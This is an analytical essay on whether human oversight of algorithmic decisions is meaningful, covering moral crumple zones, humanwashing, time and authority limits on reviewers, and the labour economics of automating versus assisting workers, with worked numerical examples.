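Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found two problems. The evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies require. Because the policies assume that they can, they also help to legitimise flawed systems. Suppose critics complain that a risk-scoring program is biased, and the agency replies that an official reviews every score. The reply sounds reassuring even though nobody has fixed the program and the official may be unable to spot the bias one case at a time.

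Green also argues that oversight rules let agencies and suppliers shift blame to frontline staff. In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after facial-recognition software matched his driving-licence photo to a shoplifter on video. The police chief blamed sloppy work by the investigators. They had been careless, but blaming them drew attention away from the software and the department's decision to use it.

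He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

A benefits agency could get this evidence by having caseworkers review 500 old claims at their normal pace, 50 of them with known errors. If the caseworkers caught only five of the errors, the agency couldn't honestly present their approval as a safeguard. It would also have to count how many correct recommendations the caseworkers changed.

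Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too general, because people and machines together sometimes outperform either alone, especially when the person is the better judge. But his proposal doesn't depend on that claim, since it requires each agency to test its own arrangement. A more serious problem is that few agencies could show that their existing human decisions are any good, so his proposal might keep a bad manual process in place and block a better automated one. Green could fairly answer that a faulty program should be examined more closely than any single official because it can repeat the same mistake in every case it handles. Even so, an agency should test the old process alongside the new one.

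### Blame without control

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can protect the reputation of a technology, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blockage accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's own cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A valve then opened to relieve the pressure but jammed open, and cooling water drained out through it. Backup pipes couldn't replace the lost water because workers had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier.

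The operators had no direct reading of the cooling-water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water in the system and shut off the emergency pumps that the automation had started. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission described wider failings at the plant, but it also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish agrees that the operators made things worse. But engineers had designed a control room that misled them, managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the blocked pipe, and regulators had neglected valve maintenance. All of them had some control over the accident, though most of them were not in the control room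 that night.

Elish thinks official rules can produce the same result in aviation. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. An autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, as on Air France 447, the autopilot has officially worked as required, which leaves only the pilot to blame.

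The 2018 Uber crash is a harder case. Elish notes that the Volvo's own safety features, which might have stopped the car, didn't work while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, Vasquez could have done better simply by watching the road, so she can deserve some blame even if she received too large a share of it.

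Elish bases her argument on a few prominent accidents and their press coverage, which aren't enough to establish how often blame falls this way. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Plaintiffs and the press blamed the manufacturer. Elish points out that investigators had months to trace the fault before the public heard about it, and that the technicians had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned. Good investigation can therefore prevent misplaced blame, but investigators need records of what the operator could see and do at the time.

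### Nominal human involvement

An organisation can also use an operator to reassure the public before anything goes wrong. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", after greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. If a lender advertised that its loan decisions had a human in the loop when an employee only clicked "confirm", applicants would probably imagine that someone was reading their file.

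Companies have had legal reasons to add a person to automated decisions. According to Wilson and colleagues, the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has special rules for decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might hope to avoid those rules by adding a person.

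A token approval shouldn't be enough to avoid the GDPR's rules on decisions based solely on automated processing. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on how to apply the GDPR, takes "solely" to mean without meaningful human intervention. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Enforcing this is difficult because a rejected applicant has no easy way to find out whether an employee spent ten minutes on the file or two seconds.

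Wilson and colleagues overstate the problem when they suggest that the GDPR gives people no protection once a human is involved, since people can still ask to see their data and have errors corrected. They also don't measure how common humanwashing is. Some organisations may sincerely believe that their reviewers catch mistakes. Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence there is of that effect, which would reveal sincere mistakes as well as deliberate deception.

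### What a person can add without improving accuracy

Human involvement can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. Accuracy measures how often decisions match some standard, but a claimant may think the standard is wrong for their case. If the rule is to reject late claims, a machine that rejects every late claim is perfectly accurate. An official who accepts a late claim from someone who was in hospital has made an error by that standard, but may have done what most people would want.

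People may also value a right of appeal to a person, even if they lose, because they can explain their circumstances to someone who has to listen and reply.

An official's authority to refuse can also protect people from unlawful orders. If a minister unlawfully ordered an agency to stop paying a group of claimants, its staff could refuse or alert a court, whereas software would carry out the order in every case at once. Staff might use this power only once in 20 years, so a study of average accuracy would almost certainly miss it.

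Officials with discretion may make exceptions for people they find sympathetic and refuse others in the same position. An agency that allows exceptions should therefore record them and compare who gets them.

Appeals may also be a better use of an official's time than routine approval. Suppose a machine decides 200 claims a day and 10 claimants appeal. In an eight-hour day, one official could spend 48 minutes on each appeal, but only 2.4 minutes on each claim if they had to approve all 200. The official would also start each appeal with the claimant's account of what went wrong.

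An appeal helps only the people who make one. If the machine wrongly rejected 20 claims and only five claimants appealed, the other 15 would get nothing, however good the appeal process was. Those who won might still have gone months without money. Hardly anyone would appeal against a payment they shouldn't have received. A right of appeal therefore doesn't justify adopting a machine that makes many mistakes.

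### A test of real control

A person has real control over a decision only if they have enough time to examine it, the information to judge it, the competence to reach their own conclusion and the authority to change the result. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, set out similar conditions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). According to Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), these include the ability to override the system, access to relevant information, expertise, and freedom to act without fear of repercussions. A later EDPS checklist (2026) adds that riskier decisions need more formal and robust oversight.

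Consider a caseworker who approves 200 machine recommendations on benefit claims in an eight-hour day, or one every 2.4 minutes without a break.

| Condition | What an inspector should check | What would fail the test |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long a careful review takes | A review needs 12 minutes and the caseworker has 2.4 |
| Information | What is on the caseworker's screen | A score and a one-line reason, without the claimant's documents |
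| Competence | Whether the caseworker can decide similar claims unaided | No practice at unaided decisions and no news of successful appeals |
| Authority | What happens after a refusal | Extra paperwork, or trouble with a manager |

The number of cases raises serious doubts about whether the caseworker has time to review them carefully. If a careful review takes 12 minutes, 200 reviews a day would take 40 hours, a full week's work. Google's Gmail reviewers may face similar pressure. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green says that people who oversee decisions to ban accounts "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

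The caseworker could divide the time unevenly. Spending one minute on each of 170 simple claims would leave 310 minutes for the other 30, or about 10 minutes each. That might give the caseworker something close to real control over those 30, but very little over the rest. If the machine picked the 30, though, its most confident mistakes would be among the claims reviewed for only one minute.

Authority can also depend on time. Suppose the caseworker may reject any recommendation but must spend 15 minutes justifying each rejection and still finish 200 claims. Each rejection takes as long as about six approvals. Ten rejections would take 150 minutes and leave about 1.7 minutes for each of the other 190 claims, so the caseworker has a strong reason not to reject recommendations despite having full formal authority to do so.

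Passing the test would show only that the caseworker could catch mistakes. A caseworker with plenty of time may still approve everything out of habit or approval fatigue. The agency would also need the kind of evidence Green wants, such as results from test claims with known errors.

This caseworker doesn't have enough time to review each claim properly, so the agency shouldn't describe all 200 claims as human decisions. It could employ five caseworkers instead of one, each reviewing 40 claims a day. If it can't afford that, it would be more honest to let the machine decide the routine claims openly, where the law allows, and have the caseworker hear appeals and review a random sample. In the EU, this would make it clear that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply.

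The test also helps decide who should answer for a mistake. A caseworker who saw proof that a claim was valid and rejected it anyway deserves blame. If the proof was on page nine of a file the caseworker had 2.4 minutes to read, the managers who set the quota should answer for the mistake, along with the supplier if its software misread the file.

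## Do employers and developers have reason to choose assistance over replacement?

Companies usually compare costs and results when choosing between a machine alone and a person with a machine. A benefits agency that employs five caseworkers instead of one pays five times as much in wages, and a private company would want something in return for the extra money. Companies have less reason to consider how the choice affects workers' pay, the supply of future experts or people outside the company.

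### Jobs as sets of tasks

Many economists analyse automation with a model developed by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which treats a job as a set of tasks. Automation moves some of those tasks from labour to capital, so a company pays for machines and software to do work that it used to pay people to do. This displacement effect reduces the share of income that goes to workers.

Two other effects can raise demand for workers. If the machine is much cheaper or better, the company can lower its prices, sell more and hire people for the tasks that machines don't do. Companies also create new tasks in which people have an advantage, such as programming after computers arrived. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect.

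The three effects are easier to compare if we write a company's wage bill as

wage bill = sales × workers' share of sales.

The table uses invented numbers for a company that starts with sales of $10 million a year.

| | Sales | Workers' share | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $10.0m | 60% | $6.0m |
| Slightly cheaper machine | $10.2m | 50% | $5.1m |
| Much cheaper machine | $13.0m | 50% | $6.5m |
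| Slightly cheaper machine, plus new tasks for people | $10.2m | 60% | $6.1m |

Acemoglu calls machines like the one in the second row "so-so technologies", meaning they are good enough to replace workers but not to raise output much. His examples include supermarket self-checkouts, where customers do the scanning that cashiers used to do. The company in the table still has a reason to buy such a machine because it saves a little money, but its workers lose $900,000 a year.

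A brilliant machine can therefore be better for workers than a mediocre one. But once the workers' share has dropped to 50 per cent, sales must grow by 20 per cent to restore the old wage bill, and customers may not want that much more of the product.

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that employment grew more slowly in the three decades before their paper because automation displaced workers from tasks faster, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks emerged more slowly and productivity growth slowed. They inferred these effects from industry-level data and did not observe individual tasks moving from people to machines.

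There is more direct evidence that new work can be good work. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, find that new work creates new areas of expertise, which employers pay extra for while they are scarce. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary of the paper, building factories in the United States during the Second World War seems to have helped local people move into better-paid, more expert work. This history doesn't guarantee that AI will create tasks that people do better than AI.

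### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that companies, engineers and governments have too much incentive to replace people. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human. Someone whose knowledge a company needs can insist on a share of its earnings. If a machine imitates that person well enough, the person loses this bargaining power, and in time perhaps political influence as well. A government could tax the machines' owners and share out the money, but people who depended on it would have little power to object if the payments stopped.

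Engineers often build machines that imitate people because a task people already do is clearly possible and gives them a target. Managers can replace a worker with a machine without redesigning the rest of the business, and labour is the largest cost in most company budgets. Brynjolfsson thinks governments add to the problem by taxing work more heavily than equipment.

Suppose an employer pays a worker $50,000 a year plus a 10 per cent payroll tax, or $55,000. A machine that does the same job for $53,000 saves the employer $2,000, even though it costs $3,000 more than the worker earns. The government loses $5,000 in payroll tax. Without the payroll tax, the employer would keep the worker.

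Brynjolfsson also compares the top US federal tax rates in 2021, which were 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. This exaggerates the difference, because companies generally paid 21 per cent on their profits before shareholders gained anything. A shareholder who bore both taxes in full would keep about 63 per cent of the profit (0.79 × 0.80), the same share as a top earner kept of each extra dollar of wages. But shareholders can postpone or avoid capital gains tax, and wages are also subject to payroll taxes. His broader claim that labour is taxed more heavily than capital is therefore still reasonable.

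He also argues that replacement is less valuable than it looks. If an inventor had automated all the work of ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and cheap pottery, but their living standards would still have been far below modern ones, which depend on goods that nobody made then. Similarly, Amazon did far more by reinventing the bookshop than it could have by giving existing shops robot cashiers.

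The Amazon example is a good argument for ambition but a weak one for the claim that markets neglect assistance, because Amazon reinvented the bookshop to make money. The change also helped customers more than booksellers. Brynjolfsson's points about tax and bargaining power are more relevant, because they identify costs that a company can ignore.

AI developers have commercial reasons to build both software that replaces workers and software that assists them. In the tax example, software that replaces the worker is worth up to $55,000 a year to the employer, while software that makes the worker 20 per cent more productive is worth about $11,000, unless the worker uses the time saved for something more valuable. But a developer can sell an assistant before the software can do the whole job. Brynjolfsson notes that reading mammograms is one of 27 tasks in a radiologist's job, and a hospital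 can buy software for that task while its radiologists do the rest.

Companies can also profit from AI inventions that either augment or displace workers. In *Displacement or Augmentation?*, Chen and Wang (2024) studied more than 140,000 American AI inventions patented between 2007 and 2023. They classed each invention as augmenting or displacing according to whether its type tended to raise or lower employment in the occupations it affected. Companies with augmenting patents became more productive, while those with displacing patents cut their operating and wage costs without becoming more productive. Both kinds of patent raised the companies' market value.

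Some patent examiners are more lenient than others, so luck partly determines which companies get patents. Chen and Wang used this to separate cause from coincidence. Their results are about companies that invent AI, and a company that only buys it may have different reasons. Only one type of AI, the kind that handles perception, counted as displacing workers.

### Automating a task that keeps other people out

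Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb doubt that the choice between automation and assistance matters as much as Brynjolfsson thinks. They argue that automating one person's skill can assist everyone who lacked it. London taxi drivers typically spend three or four years memorising the city's streets. Navigation apps gave the same ability to anyone with a phone, and companies such as Uber then let many people with a car and no special training compete with taxi drivers, whose pay fell.

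In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) model a job with two tasks, one that only some people have the skill to do and one that anyone can do. Suppose a driver who knows the streets earns a taxi company $100 a day and can be paid up to $100. People who don't know the streets earn $80 a day working for themselves. With a navigation app, anyone can bring in $130 a day, or $91 after the app's $39 cost.

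If drivers receive all of that $91, each newcomer gains $11 a day and an experienced driver who used to earn $100 loses $9. With two newcomers for every experienced driver, every three drivers together gain $13 a day, and their pay is more equal.

The drivers get the whole $91 only if companies have to compete for them. If there were plenty of drivers and only one or two companies to work for, pay could stay near $80. The newcomers would gain nothing and the experienced driver would lose $20, which is the loss of bargaining power that Brynjolfsson fears. Agrawal and colleagues accept that a trap is possible if everyone in the workforce already has the skill, because automation then lets nobody new into the job. Their opening example, the automatic telephone switch, is also a warning. Almon Strowager, a 19th-century undertaker, invented it after allegedly suspecting an operator of sending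 his calls to a rival. The switch eventually eliminated most of a job that had employed over 200,000 Americans.

In a later model, named after Steve Jobs's description of computers, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, ask which skills gain value when people get better tools. They separate skill at carrying out an improvement from judgement, which includes noticing that an improvement is possible. A worker keeps improving a product until they can't find anything else to improve. If γ is the chance of finding another improvement each time and M is the net benefit of making one, the expected value of the work is

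V = γM ÷ (1 − γ).

Someone with γ = 0.8 makes four improvements on average, and someone with γ = 0.5 makes one. The next table uses invented values of M to compare an expert, who is good at both finding and making improvements, with a novice. The tool carries out improvements equally well for both.

| | Expert | Novice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 4 × $100 = $400 | 1 × $20 = $20 | $380 |
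| Early tool | 4 × $120 = $480 | 1 × $120 = $120 | $360 |
| Better tool | 4 × $200 = $800 | 1 × $200 = $200 | $600 |

The early tool narrows the gap because it makes up for the novice's lack of skill. The better tool widens the gap in dollars again because the expert has more good ideas to use it on. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) uses a different model and also finds that inequality often falls and then rises as automation improves. Experiments in which AI helps weaker workers most may therefore be a poor guide to how better AI will affect inequality.

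Agrawal and colleagues also suggest that better tools could make full automation less likely. Good judgement becomes more valuable as tools improve, and full automation requires someone to specify that judgement in advance. This gives employers a reason to keep people, but only if people have better judgement than machines. An AI agent that finds its own improvements would remove much of the reason to keep an expert.

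### Removing the expert part or the routine part

Workers' pay may depend more on which part of their job a company automates than on how much of it. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare two American occupations that both lost a lot of routine work to computers. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping and kept the problems that required training. Inventory clerks lost some of their most skilled work, such as checking stock against records, and were left with more counting and shelving.

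| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

After inflation, accounting clerks' pay rose by 39 per cent while their numbers fell by 31 per cent. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13 per cent while their numbers almost tripled. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to how many people can do each job. Fewer people qualify when only the expert work is left, so employers have to pay them more. If the expert work goes instead, more people qualify and their competition holds pay down.

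Two occupations are weak evidence, since the growth of warehouses would also have created jobs for inventory clerks. Autor and Thompson therefore tested the idea on 303 occupations. They compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared, and rated a task as more expert if its description used rarer, more specialised words. The pattern held across the occupations. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because each clerk now does more work and companies need only so much accounting.

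The theory also assumes that one worker must do all the tasks left in a job. If a company can split off the routine tasks and give them to a lower-paid worker, removing the other tasks may have a different effect.

On this account, assisting workers doesn't necessarily protect their livelihoods. The colonoscopy software takes over part of the expert work of finding polyps. If it became good enough that a nurse with a few months' training could do the examination, more people could do the job, patients might wait less, and pay for it would probably fall. Software that only wrote up the doctor's notes would leave the expert work to the doctor, but a hospital might need fewer doctors.

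In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) distinguish simplification, which lowers the skill a task requires, from automation and augmentation. They forecast that average wages will rise by 28 per cent if AI progress is moderate. The ratio of pay near the top of the wage scale to pay near the bottom falls by 24 per cent, mainly because of simplification. But workers also build less skill, because they learn by doing tasks that stretch them.

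The forecast depends heavily on its assumptions. When Althoff and Reichardt add the costs of adopting AI, which are highest for less skilled workers, the gain in average wages shrinks from 28 per cent to 0.3 per cent, though inequality still falls. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, which uses a different task model, shows wages steady or rising in 2030 if AI lifts economic growth to as much as twice its normal rate. If growth is faster than any in history, society is much richer but knowledge workers do worse.

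### When is a reviewer worth paying?

An employer deciding whether to have a person check a machine's work can start with a simple comparison. Let r be the cost of one review, e₀ the error rate without review, e₁ the error rate with it, and L the cost of an error. Review pays when

(e₀ − e₁) × L > r.

Suppose a review costs $5, so that checking 10,000 cases costs $50,000.

| Errors without review | Errors with review | Errors prevented in 10,000 cases | Review pays if an error costs more than |
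|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3% | 100 | $500 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 20 | $2,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 2 | $25,000 |

The reviewer in the last two rows prevents a fifth of the errors, only slightly less than in the first row. Paying the reviewer becomes harder to justify mainly because a better machine leaves fewer errors to prevent. If the reviewer always prevents the same share of errors, halving the machine's error rate doubles the break-even cost.

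An employer can also review only some cases. Suppose the machine gets 100 of the 10,000 cases wrong but can mark 1,000 cases as doubtful, and these include 60 of the errors. Checking the doubtful cases costs $5,000 and prevents 12 errors, or about $417 per error. Checking the other 9,000 costs $45,000 and prevents eight, or $5,625 per error. A company whose errors cost $1,000 each should check only the doubtful cases.

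Companies that use many AI agents may have to be selective about which agent output people read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many of them built tools to monitor the agents instead.

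The comparison depends on the employer's estimate of L, an average that can be hard to estimate from a sample. If 99 errors in 100 cost $100 each and the other costs $1 million, the average is about $10,000. A manager who looked at 30 past errors would probably see only cheap ones and conclude that review was a waste of money. Companies can misjudge the comparison even when the stakes are ordinary. Klarna, for example, later admitted that it had given cost too much weight.

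The employer may also ignore costs that fall on other people. Suppose a wrongly rejected insurance claim costs the insurer $300 to fix and the claimant $2,700. The total of $3,000 would justify the review in the second row of the table, but the insurer has no financial reason to count the claimant's share. Compensation or fines could change that, provided claimants discover the error and complain.

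Training is another benefit that employers tend to undervalue. Suppose each review also teaches the reviewer something worth $2 in future work, but half of all reviewers leave before their employer benefits. The employer should count only $1, which lowers the break-even error cost in the second row from $2,500 to $2,000. Counting the full $2 would lower it to $1,500. If errors cost $1,800, the employer would skip reviews that are worthwhile for the economy as a whole.

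Brynjolfsson makes the same point about training in general, and wants governments to provide it or pay companies to do so. His argument depends on people learning from the work, so a subsidy would not produce experts if reviewers approved everything without reading it. The trials of learning with AI gave mixed results on whether people learn.

### What employers have done so far

In its regular Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) classes a conversation with its Claude models as augmentation if the user works through the task with Claude, and as automation if the user hands the task over. In November 2025, 52 per cent of conversations were augmentation and 45 per cent automation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. Automation was more common where businesses had connected Claude directly to their own software.

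These labels are a poor measure of replacement. Someone who asks Claude to translate a letter counts as automating, even if nobody lost work as a result. So does someone who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. A company that cut a team from ten people to five, each working closely with Claude, would count as augmenting.

The split has probably also moved since then, as more people use agents. In the June 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) compared its chat products with Claude Code, its agent for programming and other long tasks. People who had Claude write a blog post or article typically went back and forth 13 times in the chat products, but wrote only one prompt in Claude Code.

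Google DeepMind's figures suggest that a developer can have AI write most of its code and still need people. In October 2026 it reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). "Steer" could mean a short instruction or hours of correction, so the figure doesn't measure how much work was left for people. It does show that one of the most capable AI developers had not found it practical to remove them from most changes.

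Employers seem to be cutting jobs mainly by not filling them. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising people's roles. Anthropic's customers are not typical employers, and companies may prefer not to tell a supplier about layoffs. Wilmers and colleagues found a similar change inside Anthropic, where junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring. Its hiring managers had come to emphasise judgement more and technical implementation less, much as the bicycle model would predict.

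Larger studies of young workers disagree about how much AI has affected their employment. In *No Widespread Displacement...* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

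The French result is less reassuring than it sounds, because headcount responds slowly to a change in hiring. If a company of 100 people loses ten a year and hires eight replacements instead of ten, its hiring drops 20 per cent but its headcount drops only 2 per cent in the first year. Nearly all the loss falls on job seekers, who are often young.

The Canadian result is a stronger objection, because youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy could produce that pattern without AI. It could also explain part of the American gap if the exposed occupations, such as programming, had hired unusually heavily a few years earlier. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare companies that adopted AI early with similar companies in the same trade that adopted it late.

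Whatever the cause, a company that hires fewer juniors can still hope to recruit experienced people other companies trained. If most companies do the same, there will be fewer experienced people to recruit, and a competent review will cost more.
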